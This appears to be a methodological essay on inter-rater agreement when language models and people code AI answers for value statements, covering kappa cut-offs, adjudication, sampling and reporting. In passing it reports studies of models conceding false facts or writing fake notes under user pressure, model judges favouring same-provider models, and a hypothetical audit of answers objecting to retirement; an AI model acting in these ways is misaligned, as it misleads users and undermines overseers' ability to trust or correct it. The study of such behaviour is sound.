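If a team codes the same answers twice with the same model, kappa between the two runs measures the model's repeatability, not agreement between auditors.

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had models and three trained people apply 72 codes to messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. Four models coded the messages twice, with kappas of 0.871 to 0.995 between runs, and each chose exactly the same set of codes both times for 71% to 99% of messages. No model in the main comparison matched the human coders' sets exactly on more than 18% of messages.

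A model can also apply an unclear definition consistently. In Liu's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, four models and two people scored how well 200 British parliamentary speeches dealt with opposing arguments. Each model scored every speech five times and, on average, gave the same score all five times for 69% of speeches. The two people's scores had a weighted kappa of only 0.05. One person gave the top score to 48% of speeches and the other to 1%, and both could defend their reading of the codebook. Rerunning the models would not have shown that the codebook was ambiguous.

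### Six model coders and three people

*Conduct Under Pressure* examined how 60 language models responded when a user pushed them to accept a false fact, write a fake doctor's note or approve a bad plan. Its 17 codes described a model's manner, such as warning the user or citing its own rules. Six language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI applied the codes, and a code counted if at least three chose it. Three people, including the study's author, coded 50 of the same transcripts.

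The models had an alpha of 0.66. The people had an alpha of 0.46 before the author ruled on cases where the human and model codes differed. The table compares the models' combined codes with each person's first pass and with the author's codes after these rulings.

| Code | Kappa with author, first pass | Kappa with first student | Kappa with second student | Kappa with author, after rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
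| Gave in and conceded the point | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Held firm and warned the user | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Held firm and cited itself | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Held firm and explained | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The last column contains the highest and lowest of the 17 adjudicated kappas, 0.87 and 0.21. For warnings, the author's agreement with the models rose from 0.34 to 0.87 even though the models' codes did not change. The author calls the overall match after adjudication "partly circular". The rulings added 113 codes to the human passes, and at least three models had already proposed 112 of them.

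The author probably had missed some real warnings, though. The rulings also raised the author's kappa on this code from 0.26 to 0.80 with another person who had never seen the models' codes. The adjudicated figures measure how well the models match one person's considered rulings. The first-pass figures are a better guide to how well the models would match someone new.

Of these codes, "citing itself" is the closest to a value statement. It covers a model's references to its own rules or to being an AI. The models applied it to eight of the 50 transcripts, while the three people applied it to two, six and none.

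The study also tested whether the coders favoured models from their own company. Two of the six coders were Anthropic models, and the study found that Anthropic's models named the user's feelings unusually often. Differences between companies accounted for 59% of the variation in this behaviour, and for 57% when the author removed Anthropic's coders. Google's models cited themselves most often, and the share for that behaviour fell from 52% to 47% without Google's coders. The share fell most for giving in with a warning, from 58% to 43%, but all six main differences between companies remained statistically significant.

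This test can detect coders that favour their own company, but not a mistake that coders from all three companies share. A simple text search, which involved no model's judgement, provided a separate check. How often a model used self-referring phrases correlated at 0.75 with how often the coders found it citing itself.

### When a model agrees with people better than they agree with each other

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested ways of adapting a model's advice to a user's values. As a check, 52 people and a GPT-4o judge rated the advice from 1 to 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.21 between the judge and a person, but only 0.10 between two people.

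These ratings were for logical quality, not values. In a separate test, 51 people rated how strongly responses expressed particular values, and their 3,060 ratings correlated at 0.48 with a model's. The paper relies on earlier research for agreement between people on values, so its doubled kappa is not evidence that models code values better than people do.

A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other if it makes fewer idiosyncratic errors. Suppose two people each code a balanced yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 68% of answers, for a kappa of 0.36. A model that is right 95% of the time agrees with each person on 77%, for a kappa of 0.54. Agreement with the model is higher because it adds fewer errors to the comparison than a second person would.

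The same thing happens when people tend to share a wrong reading. If most people treat any mention of training as an expression of doubt, a model that always does so will agree with them more than they agree with each other, and it will make their mistake more consistently than they do.

A judge can also have a higher kappa and still be biased in a way that matters. In the logic ratings, people gave ordinary responses a mean of 4.10 and the most heavily personalised ones 3.88. The judge gave them 3.97 and 3.41, a gap more than twice as large.

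Models sometimes agree with people more than people agree with each other, but not always. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people sorted 88 papers into 22 problem types with a kappa of 0.62, and a model's kappas with them ranged from 0.64 to 0.80. When they coded the papers' research approach, the two people had a kappa of 0.68, and the model's kappas with them ranged from 0.59 to 0.68.

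Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared 13 models with three people on coding tasks from 14 political science studies. All but one older, weaker model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Models also disagreed more on the texts that divided people, and a clearer codebook raised agreement among both models and people. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that annotation quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders. That conclusion seems too strong for texts on which people and models all agree, because both may have misread them in the same way.

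Low agreement with people doesn't prove that a model is wrong, either. Liu and colleagues found that the average overlap between sets of codes was 0.52 for two people and 0.30 for a person and a model. But an expert who compared human and model codes without knowing their source preferred the human codes 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%. For several codes, the expert rejected a reading that the people shared. The result depends on one expert's judgement, but the people had also trained together in three rounds and may have learned habits that were not in the codebook.

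### Safeguards and their limits

In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) used Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini to code six models' answers to moral dilemmas, and none coded its own answers. This prevents a model from favouring its own answers, but it may still share errors with a related model whose answers it codes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers themselves. An audit of a Claude model should therefore probably exclude other Claude models as coders too.

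Self-exclusion also leaves gaps in the data. In Powdthavee's design, an answer from Claude had two eligible coders, while an answer from Llama had three. An audit with this design therefore needs a statistic that allows for missing codes, such as Krippendorff's alpha.

**People code before they see the models' codes.** This avoids the anchoring that can occur when people review a model's tags, but it does not correct misreadings that people and models share. Comparing people with models is also fairest when both have the same instructions, so Nakamura and colleagues did not let their human coders discuss difficult cases.

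The human auditors also need to code the right sample. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to choose answers for human review. This works well for finding ambiguous answers, but it would have missed all 29 unanimous mistakes in Kohli's study. A team should therefore add a random sample of answers on which the models agree.

**An equivalence test compares model–human agreement with human–human agreement.** Liu's thesis compared the AC1 between the four models' combined scores and the lead human coder with the AC1 between the two human coders. The combined scores passed if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lay within ±0.10. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which could mean that the sample was too small.

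For opposing arguments, the difference was 0.00, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.06, so the models passed. But the two people agreed poorly with each other, with an AC1 of only 0.48 and a kappa of 0.05, so the models had matched a poor standard. The thesis recommends that people decide these scores.

The result also depended on which human coder was the reference. The models' AC1 with the other coder was 0.76, far above the human–human figure, and they would have failed the test because it also rejects agreement that is too high. The margin of 0.10 was a judgement about how large a difference matters.

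*Conduct Under Pressure* used a related test of whether a model matches the remaining people better than a left-out person does. Four of the six models passed with the people's original codes. None passed after adjudication, because the people then agreed with each other much more closely.

### How settling disagreements changes the reported rate

Before auditors can publish one rate for a value, they need a rule for answers on which the coders disagree. Suppose three language models code whether each of 100 answers expresses a value. Twenty answers get three yes codes, 10 get two, 15 get one, and 55 get none. Fleiss' kappa for these codes is 0.61.

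| Rule | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| Yes only if all three say yes | 20% |
| Yes if a majority say yes | 30% |
| Yes if any coder says yes | 45% |

The codes and kappa are the same in every row, but the highest rate is more than twice the lowest. A "conservative" rule that records the value as absent whenever the coders disagree gives a rate of 20%.

Powdthavee used a rule of this kind. The models coded reasoning on a five-step scale, from general moral philosophy to a diagnosis of whether institutions work. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.49, below the 0.70 that Powdthavee had required in advance, so the planned test became exploratory. When the models disagreed, the answer received the lower code.

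Powdthavee chose this rule to work against the predicted effect, and acknowledges that it underestimates reasoning about institutions. It also tends to increase the share of answers in the lowest category, which was 74% for dilemmas about institutions. No rule is conservative for every code in an audit that publishes such shares, because lowering one code's share raises another's.

Models can also settle disagreements by discussing them. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had two model coders work separately and then debate the cases they coded differently. Across four datasets, intense debates that ended without agreement were associated with more accurate coding. Consensus after a debate is therefore poor evidence that a code is right, and a team should calculate agreement from the codes the models assigned before the debate.

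## How much agreement does an audit need before its findings can be relied on?

An audit needs enough agreement to rule out coding error as the explanation for its finding, so the amount depends on the finding. Coding errors too small to explain a ten-point gap between two models can still invalidate a claim that a model states some value in only 5% of its answers. But researchers tend to compare their kappa, alpha or ICC with a fixed cut-off.

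### Where the usual cut-offs come from

Landis and Koch (1977) introduced the best-known labels for kappa in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* because they needed consistent terms for a worked example. In it, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted the same patients into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. They chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, which gives kappas of 0.21 and 0.30, both labelled "fair". Landis and Koch call their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offer them only as benchmarks for discussing this example. Bland also gives a version by Altman that replaces "substantial" with "good" and "slight" with "poor".

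*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.8 cut-off for alpha to Krippendorff's 1980 observation that, in research practice, correlations between hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is below 0.8. Most audits of value statements publish rates, not correlations, so this observation doesn't directly apply to them. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) takes its bands for interpreting alpha from the 2019 edition of Krippendorff's textbook.

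Many researchers interpret the ICC using the bands that Koo and Li suggest in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*. Koo and Li suggest these bands for studies with at least 30 varied cases and three raters, and they warn that no standard values exist for acceptable reliability.

| Statistic | Usual bands |
|---|---|
| Kappa | Below 0 poor, 0–0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, 0.81–1 almost perfect |
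| Alpha | 0.800 or more reliable, 0.667–0.800 enough for tentative conclusions, lower values unreliable |
| ICC | Below 0.5 poor, 0.5–0.75 moderate, 0.75–0.9 good, above 0.9 excellent |

### Why one cut-off can't serve every code

For auditors of a given accuracy, kappa falls as a code becomes very rare or very common, so they must be more accurate on those codes to reach the same cut-off. If two auditors make independent errors, each must code about 95% of answers correctly to reach a kappa of 0.80 when the code applies to half of the answers, and about 99% when it applies to only 5%. A team that required 0.80 for every code would tend to discard its rare codes, even if its auditors recognised them just as well as the common ones.

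The ICC has the same problem when answers are similar. The earlier ICC of 0.83 for varied answers would fall in the "good" band and the 0.38 for similar ones in the "poor" band, although the auditors differed by one point in both cases.

### The lower confidence limit

Koo and Li recommend applying the bands to the 95% confidence interval instead of the estimate. In their example, an ICC of 0.932 has an interval from 0.879 to 0.965, so they call the reliability "good" to "excellent".

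This rule is much stricter for a small audit. In the worked example for kappa, auditors A and B coded 100 answers and had a kappa of 0.70, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.84. The estimate passes a cut-off of 0.667, but the interval extends well below it. If kappa stayed at 0.70, the team would need about 1,800 answers to raise the lower limit to 0.667. If a clearer codebook raised kappa to 0.80, the original 100 would be enough, because the lower limit would be 0.68. Improving the codebook would probably take less work than coding the extra answers.

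Agreement can be significantly better than chance and still be too low to rely on. With enough answers, even a kappa of 0.10 would pass a significance test. Hayes and Krippendorff call this test irrelevant to reliability, because researchers need to know whether the remaining disagreement is tolerable.

### What coding errors do to a finding

The effect of errors on a rate depends on the auditors' sensitivity (how often they find a value that is present) and specificity (how often they correctly find none):

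reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model states a value in 50 of 1,000 answers, and the auditors' sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. The auditors find the value in 45 of those 50 answers, but also in 95 of the other 950. They report a rate of 14% when the true rate is 5%, and about two-thirds of the 140 answers they flag don't contain the value.

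Comparisons between models are more reliable. If two models actually state a value in 30% and 20% of answers, the same auditors report 34% and 26%. The difference shrinks from ten points to eight because it is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, or 0.8. The ranking is still correct, but auditors would need about three-quarters more answers to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

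The table assumes equal sensitivity and specificity and independent errors.

| Answers coded correctly | Kappa if the true rate is 5% | Rate reported for a true 5% | Kappa if the true rate is 50% | Rate reported for a true 50% | Gap reported for a true 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.25 | 14% | 0.64 | 50% | 8 points |
| 95% | 0.45 | 9.5% | 0.81 | 50% | 9 points |
| 99% | 0.82 | 5.9% | 0.96 | 50% | 9.8 points |

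A team needs auditors who are right about 99% of the time to report how often a rare value is stated to within a percentage point. Accuracy of 90% may be enough to tell which of two models states a value more often, even though the resulting kappa would fall below the usual cut-offs. A true rate of 50% is estimated correctly in every row because the false yeses and false noes cancel, but that would not help anyone studying individual answers.

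The comparison between models is reliable only if the auditors make errors at the same rates for both. Suppose two models each state a value in 20% of answers, but auditors often mistake the second model's wordier style for the value, so specificity is 0.9 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The auditors would report 26% and 34%. This eight-point gap is as large as the one in the earlier comparison, where the models really differed.

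Reidsma and Carletta show in a simulation that patterned coding errors can produce misleading results even when agreement is high. They trained a neural network to predict codes that contained deliberate errors, then tested it against both the faulty codes and the true ones. When the errors were random, the network scored higher on the true codes than on the faulty ones. When the simulated coder overused one code, the network learned to overuse it too, and could score higher on the faulty codes than on the true ones. If the relationship between the inputs and the true codes was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8. An audit team could make a similar mistake if one auditor overused the code for a value on one topic and the team then reported a link between that topic and the value.

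### Setting a cut-off from the error it allows

In *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018) worked out their own cut-off for a task in which people timed events in a video of someone moving blocks. Three experts recorded 300 event times, and the average of their measurements became the reference. Beckler and colleagues then simulated 4,900 evaluators with different mixtures of random and systematic error, and calculated each one's alpha and percentage error against the reference. They used the results to find the worst error to expect at any level of alpha, and chose a cut-off that suited the task.

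In a test of newly trained evaluators, all had an alpha above 0.9. The usual cut-off of 0.8 would have accepted all of them, but the new cut-off rejected one whose error was relatively high.

An audit team could do the same with codes. It would take a plausible set of true codes, add errors of different kinds, and record both kappa and the error in the published rate. The result would apply only to codes of about the same prevalence, so a rare value and a common hedge would need separate simulations.

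### When a team can estimate the error rates

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, a team needs a reference set of answers whose correct codes it already knows. It could write test answers that clearly meet or fail the definition, but these may be easier to code than real ones. It could also have a panel decide the codes for real answers, but an "error" would then mean a disagreement with the panel.

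With known error rates, the team can correct a published rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the rare value, this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.05. But when the rate is low, a small error in specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. If specificity were 0.86 instead of 0.90, false yeses alone would account for the whole 14%, and the corrected rate would be zero. A reference set with 100 answers that lack the value is too small to rule this out, since the 95% interval around an observed specificity of 0.90 would run from about 0.84 to 0.96. With 1,000 such answers, the uncertainty in specificity would leave a corrected rate between about 3% and 7%.

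Without a reference set, agreement between two auditors isn't enough to estimate their error rates. Their yes-or-no table contains three independent figures, but there are five unknowns: the true rate and each auditor's sensitivity and specificity. Three auditors provide seven figures for seven unknowns, so a statistical model can estimate them if the auditors' errors are independent. Errors aren't independent when auditors share a misreading, as language models often do.

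Sometimes no reference set is possible, even in principle. If competent readers still disagree about what an answer means after long discussion, there is no correct code to measure errors against.

### High agreement on a wrong reading

Artstein (2012) compares agreement to a thermometer that gives consistent readings but may be badly calibrated. Reliability is a minimum requirement, and someone still has to check whether the codes make sense.

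*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts a case in which researchers sorted television programmes by how violent they were and focused on getting coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would accept that grouping, however consistently the coders applied the rules.

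The equivalent for value statements might be a trained disclaimer. In a hypothetical audit, 60 of a model's 100 answers contain the sentence "As an AI, I have no personal preferences", because training made it a stock response to any question containing "prefer". Only 15 answers give any reasons for the claim. Every auditor codes all 60 as "sincerely believes it has no preferences". Kappa is 1, and more auditors trained on the same codebook would probably make the same mistake.

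The team could discover the problem by asking the system which music teenagers prefer and getting the same sentence. It could then rename the code "contains a denial of preferences", so that the 60% accurately describes the text. A second code for answers that give reasons would have a rate of 15%. Neither code requires auditors to judge sincerity, which they can't determine from the text.

Auditors may also need to know where a text came from. Webb, McColley and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Assessment of Undergraduate Reflective Practice*, quote a biomedical engineering student who wrote about treating Leah after she ate bad shrimp. Leah was an orange used as a pretend patient in a class exercise. The researchers knew this, but two outsiders could easily have agreed that the student had treated a real person.

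### The case for not computing agreement

Some qualitative researchers decline to calculate agreement. In reflexive thematic analysis, associated with Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, researchers develop an interpretation through repeated reading and document how they reached it. Webb and colleagues note that its proponents caution against treating inter-rater reliability as a universal mark of quality. If two people interpret an interview differently, each may have noticed something worth knowing, and requiring them to agree could discard both insights.

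Prock, Bertini and Correll (2026), in *Charting the Moral Universe*, took a similar position when they studied people's values. They interviewed 20 experts in data visualisation about what makes good work and a good designer. Two researchers coded each of the first six transcripts and discussed their differences, then a single researcher coded each of the other 14. The main result was a list of 68 values in nine groups. Prock and colleagues write that their codes are "not strictly amenable" to measures such as inter-rater reliability, because they wanted to find the range of values and prompt discussion, not account for every mention.

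This is a good argument for a list of values, because a second reader who finds a 69th value adds to the list without contradicting the first reader. It is a poor argument for a percentage, because reporting that 66.6% of responses express uncertainty about consciousness implies that someone else who applied the same definition would get a similar figure. If they wouldn't, the figure depends on the auditor as much as on the model. Even "most answers" is a claim about frequency, so an audit that leaves out percentages still needs repeatable codes.

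Webb and colleagues make the same distinction, arguing that codebooks intended for reuse, comparison or automated coding often need evidence that independent coders can apply them consistently. Auditors can use open interpretation to find out what a model's answers contain, then measure agreement on the codes they count.

### Carelessness, a vague codebook or an ambiguous statement

A low coefficient isn't enough to explain why auditors disagreed. Artstein warns in a handbook chapter that overall coefficients can hide differences between annotators and between easy and difficult items, and recommends using agreement studies to explore these patterns as well as to accept or reject a scheme.

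A useful test is to have the same auditors recode some answers later without seeing their first codes. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes comparing this self-agreement with agreement between annotators. If annotators repeat their own codes but disagree with each other, they probably have different perspectives. If they agree neither with each other nor with their own earlier codes, the text may be ambiguous or difficult. If they agree with each other but not with their own earlier codes, the paper suggests the cause may be systematic errors.

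Having auditors code the same answers again can't separate every cause of disagreement. An auditor who firmly misunderstands a vague definition will repeat the same code, and so will one who has a defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence. Auditors' written reasons help distinguish these cases, as does checking which answers caused the disagreements.

| Likely cause | When the same auditor recodes | Written reasons | Where the disagreements occur | What to do |
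|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Codes often change | The auditor withdraws the code when asked about it | Scattered across answers | Retrain the auditors or shorten their sessions |
| Vague codebook | Codes mostly stay the same | Auditors understand the definition differently | Concentrated in one code or type of phrase | Revise the definition and test it on new answers |
| Ambiguous statement | Codes may stay the same or waver | Auditors share a definition but read the words differently | Concentrated in particular answers | Keep the different readings |

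The honesty reply from the first section has two of these problems. A better definition can settle whether any mention of training counts, but the "it" in "I endorse it" would still be ambiguous under any definition.

Item-by-item disagreement is most informative when there are several auditors. If five auditors each make random slips on 5% of 100 answers, about 20 answers will have one dissenter and only about two will have more. If the auditors instead split three to two on a dozen answers, the number of dissenting codes is nearly the same, but carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

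A team with only two auditors can still check whether their disagreements run in one direction. In the data used by Landis and Koch, one neurologist called 38 Winnipeg patients "certain" or "probable" and the other chose the opposite label. The Winnipeg neurologist chose "certain" in 33 of these cases. Random errors are unlikely to produce such a pattern, so the two doctors probably had different standards for certainty.

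Kraus and Kroll warn that trying to define a vague concept exhaustively can prevent annotators from using their ordinary understanding of it. Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement about observable features, such as how often a name occurs, as noise to remove. But when a task depends on people's beliefs and experience, they expect different readings and recommend analysing them.

### When to publish the spread of readings

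A majority code works well if disagreements come from independent mistakes. Five auditors who are each right about 90% of the time would reach the right majority code for about 99% of answers. If a statement supports two readings, the majority code shows only which one this group of auditors preferred.

If auditors still disagree after the team has revised the codebook, and can defend their codes when they see the answers again, the audit should report how they split. Suppose five auditors all find a value in 40 of 100 answers, all find it absent in 30, and split on the other 30, with three finding it and two not. Going by the majority, the value appears in 70% of answers, although the auditors' own rates average 58%. It would be more informative to report that 40% of answers clearly state the value, 30% clearly don't, and careful readers disagree about the other 30%.

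Answers that divide the auditors may not affect a comparison between models. If a second model clearly states the value in 15% of answers and auditors are divided on another 20%, its rate is at most 35%. That is below the first model's minimum of 40%, so the first model states the value more often however the divided answers are read. If the second model's figures were 30% and 25%, its rate could be between 30% and 55%, which overlaps with the first model's range of 40% to 70%. The ranking would then depend on how people read the divided answers, and an audit that reports one model as higher should say so.

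## What must be reported so that agreement can be compared between studies?

Suppose two teams audit the same model and code whether each answer expresses an objection to being retired. In both audits, the auditors disagree about 50 of 500 answers. Audit X reports a kappa of 0.45 and Audit Y an alpha of 0.80, so by the usual bands, agreement is only moderate in X but reliable in Y.

| | Both say yes | Only the first does | Only the second does | Neither does | Observed agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
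|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit X | 26 | 25 | 25 | 424 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Audit Y | 225 | 25 | 25 | 225 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The gap between the audits comes from how they sampled answers. Audit X drew its answers at random, while Audit Y used a language model to flag answers that might contain an objection and took half of its sample from those. The choice of coefficient explains none of the gap, because kappa and alpha are the same within each audit.

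A reader can't discover this from the two coefficients alone, or rule out other explanations. For instance, Audit Y's team might have calculated alpha after its auditors discussed their disagreements. To compare the audits, the reader needs the counts, how each team chose its answers, and enough detail about the coding to tell whether both teams measured the same thing.

### What existing standards cover

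The main reporting standard is the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), which Kottner and colleagues published in 2011 for health research. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) lists its 15 items. Many apply unchanged to an audit of value statements, such as how the researchers chose the sample, whether raters worked independently, what training they had, and how uncertain the estimates are. The last item, which covers detailed results "if possible", comes closest to requiring a cross-table, but no item specifically does.

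GRRAS also has no item for a model's version, its prompts or its sampling settings, which control how random its output is. It has an item for the number of "replicate observations", but an audit can repeat its interviews, a person's coding or a model auditor's coding, so one count isn't enough.

A successor to GRRAS is in preparation. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) describes the literature review that will inform its first draft. The review excludes data on the reliability of automated systems, so the new guidelines may contain little about model auditors unless experts add it at the later consensus stage.

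Researchers who use models to label text have proposed their own standards. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, call for reporting the exact model and version, prompts, decision rules and sampling settings. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) adds the time of each call to the model and a log of earlier prompts, since small revisions to a prompt can change the results considerably. The checklist in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) includes testing the model on a fixed set of items before and after a version change.

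An audit of value statements may use one model to answer questions, another to ask them and a third to code the answers. The audit should report these details for all three models.

The coding procedure can change a published rate. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 coded 186 claims about the inner workings of neural networks. Using the same codebook, it judged 53.5% of them to be overclaims when it could look things up and people oversaw and refined its work, but 41.9% when it received a single fixed prompt for each claim.

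Temperature, the main setting for randomness, may have little effect within its normal range but a large effect beyond it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) reports that kappa for DeepSeek-V4 Pro stayed around 0.77 to 0.80 as temperature rose from 0 to 1, but both runs at 1.5 failed completely. Most such failures happened because the models could no longer produce output in the required format.

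### A minimum report

| What to publish | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| A cross-table for every code and pair of auditors, from before any discussion | To recalculate other coefficients without the effect of discussion |
| Each auditor's rate for the code | To see auditor bias |
| The coefficient's full name, with its weights, distance function or ICC form | The same codes can give very different values |
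| A 95% interval and the method used to calculate it | To judge whether two figures really differ |
| The unit and the number of units | Rates and agreement both depend on it |
| How the team chose the answers | An unusual sample changes kappa |
| Missing and "unclear" codes for each auditor | Leaving out difficult answers raises agreement |
| Who coded, how they trained and what they could see | Seeing someone else's codes can raise agreement |
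| The codebook, word for word | Small changes in wording can change the codes |
| The version, prompts, settings and dates for every model | To repeat the interviews and the coding |
| The number of interviews per question, and any repeated coding | To separate the model's variation from the auditors' |

The cross-table is the most useful item to report. If two auditors coded every answer yes or no, its four counts are enough to calculate kappa, Scott's pi, alpha, PABAK, AC1, and positive and negative agreement. With more auditors, a table for each pair is enough to calculate Fleiss' and Conger's kappa, provided every auditor coded every answer. Calculating alpha with missing codes requires the individual codes, as does calculating confidence intervals that allow for related answers. Publishing a file with one row per judgement that identifies the question, answer, auditor and code is therefore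 better still.

Chen, Faris and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data*, also recommend publishing every cell of the agreement table, along with kappa, prevalence, and positive and negative agreement. They compared the diagnoses hospital coders recorded for 4,008 patients with those reviewers found in the patients' full charts. The coders recorded obesity in 1.9% of patients and the reviewers in 8.3%. PABAK for obesity was 0.86, but kappa was only 0.28 and positive agreement 0.30.

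The coders had instructions not to record obesity even when a chart mentioned it, because it might not affect the patient's treatment or length of stay. This rule helps explain the low agreement, which a reader who didn't know about it might have blamed on careless coding.

Studies that use language models as auditors must also report the exact wording of the codebook, not a paraphrase, because rewording a rule can change the models' verdicts. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) had language models judge support conversations against rules written in different ways. When a rule was reworded without changing its meaning, such as from a positive to a negative form, the six main models changed their verdicts in 11% to 15% of cases.

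Their paper is also a good example of how to report missing codes. Of 88,704 verdicts, 1.4% were missing, nearly all from one model that often reached its output limit and lost 9.5% of its verdicts. Han and Kim left this model out of their main tests. They also reported agreement between repeated runs (Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 to 0.97) separately from agreement between models.

Other studies have extended GRRAS in similar ways. *Inter‐Rater Reliability in Pre‐Anaesthetic Airway Assessment*, a protocol for a systematic review, takes items from GRRAS and adds the handling of missing or indeterminate data. *How does AI-generated assessment compare to expert assessment in simulation-based experiences* used an AI rater, followed GRRAS, and also reported how often the human and the AI each gave a "yes" rating, to check whether one was more lenient.

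Many papers still omit basic details. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract information about 2,667 human annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers described annotator recruitment for 90.4% of tasks, but released the guidelines for only 34.1% and mentioned annotator training for 18.7%. Studies that evaluated models reported less than those that built datasets.

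A checklist may not be enough to improve reporting. Leading conferences in the field introduced one in 2022, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. Reporting was already improving before then, and it improved more slowly afterwards.

### Samples with extra rare codes

A random sample may contain very few examples of a rare code, so teams often add more. This helps them test whether auditors can recognise the code, but it also changes kappa.

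Chen and colleagues measured the effect by drawing different samples from the same hospital records. The restricted sample contained only patients for whom the coders had recorded hypertension, a heart attack or heart failure. The case-control sample had equal numbers of patients with and without recorded hypertension. The table gives the results for hypertension. Its last column, calculated from the published cells, is the share of cases in the charts that the coders missed.

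| Sample | Records | Recorded rate | Observed agreement | Kappa | Cases missed by coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4,008 | 22% | 0.89 | 0.72 | 32% |
| Restricted | 1,126 | 79% | 0.89 | 0.69 | 7% |
| Case-control | 1,774 | 50% | 0.91 | 0.82 | 11% |

The coders did the same work in every row, but kappa for heart attacks rose from 0.71 in the random sample to 0.88 in a case-control sample.

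The last column shows a more serious problem than the change in kappa. Because the researchers used the coders' own records to choose the smaller samples, they left out most of the patients whose hypertension the coders had missed. Auditors who choose their check sample from answers a model has flagged will leave out the model's omissions in the same way.

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a model to find Reddit posts about harm from AI. It flagged 575,000 of about 5.7 million posts, roughly a tenth. Two researchers judged whether the model's labels were correct for 50 flagged and 50 unflagged posts, then settled their disagreements. The team reported that the model had found 97% of the posts about harm.

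The 97% figure applies to the balanced sample. The results imply that 35 of the 50 flags were correct and that the model missed one of the 50 other posts. In the full collection, the same rates would mean about 400,000 correct flags and 100,000 missed posts, so the model would have found only about 80% of the posts it should have flagged. This estimate is very rough because it depends on a single missed post, but the 97% is unreliable for the same reason.

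Readers can reweight agreement between auditors in the same way if the team publishes a separate table for each group. Suppose the model in Audit Y had flagged 5% of all answers.

| Audit Y | Both say yes | Only the first does | Only the second does | Neither does | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 flagged answers | 222 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 250 other answers | 3 | 13 | 13 | 221 | 0.13 |
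| All 500, as sampled | 225 | 25 | 25 | 225 | 0.80 |
| Reweighted to 5% flagged | 5.6% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 84.1% | 0.46 |

We get the last row by multiplying the shares for flagged answers by 0.05 and the shares for the other answers by 0.95, then adding the results. Kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.46, which is almost the same as in Audit X. Averaging the two groups' kappas would not work, because most of the variation in the codes is between the groups.

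Reweighting made a large difference in a study of breast biopsies. Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, included extra cases of two uncommon, hard-to-diagnose conditions and planned to adjust for this later. On the resulting test set, individual pathologists matched the expert panel's diagnosis 75.3% of the time (*Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*).

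*Variability in Pathologists' Interpretations of Individual Breast Biopsy Slides* (Elmore, Nelson and colleagues, 2016) estimated how much pathologists would disagree across an ordinary mix of patients. The ASCO Post reports that disagreement would be about 8% for women aged 50 to 59, compared with about 25% on the test cases. Both figures are correct, but they describe different sets of cases. Oster and colleagues suggest adding a description of the source population to GRRAS, which would help readers tell which figure they have.

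### Answers to the same question

Answers to one question tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated answers. If every question has the same number of answers, the effective number is

effective number = total answers / (1 + (answers per question − 1) × within-question correlation)

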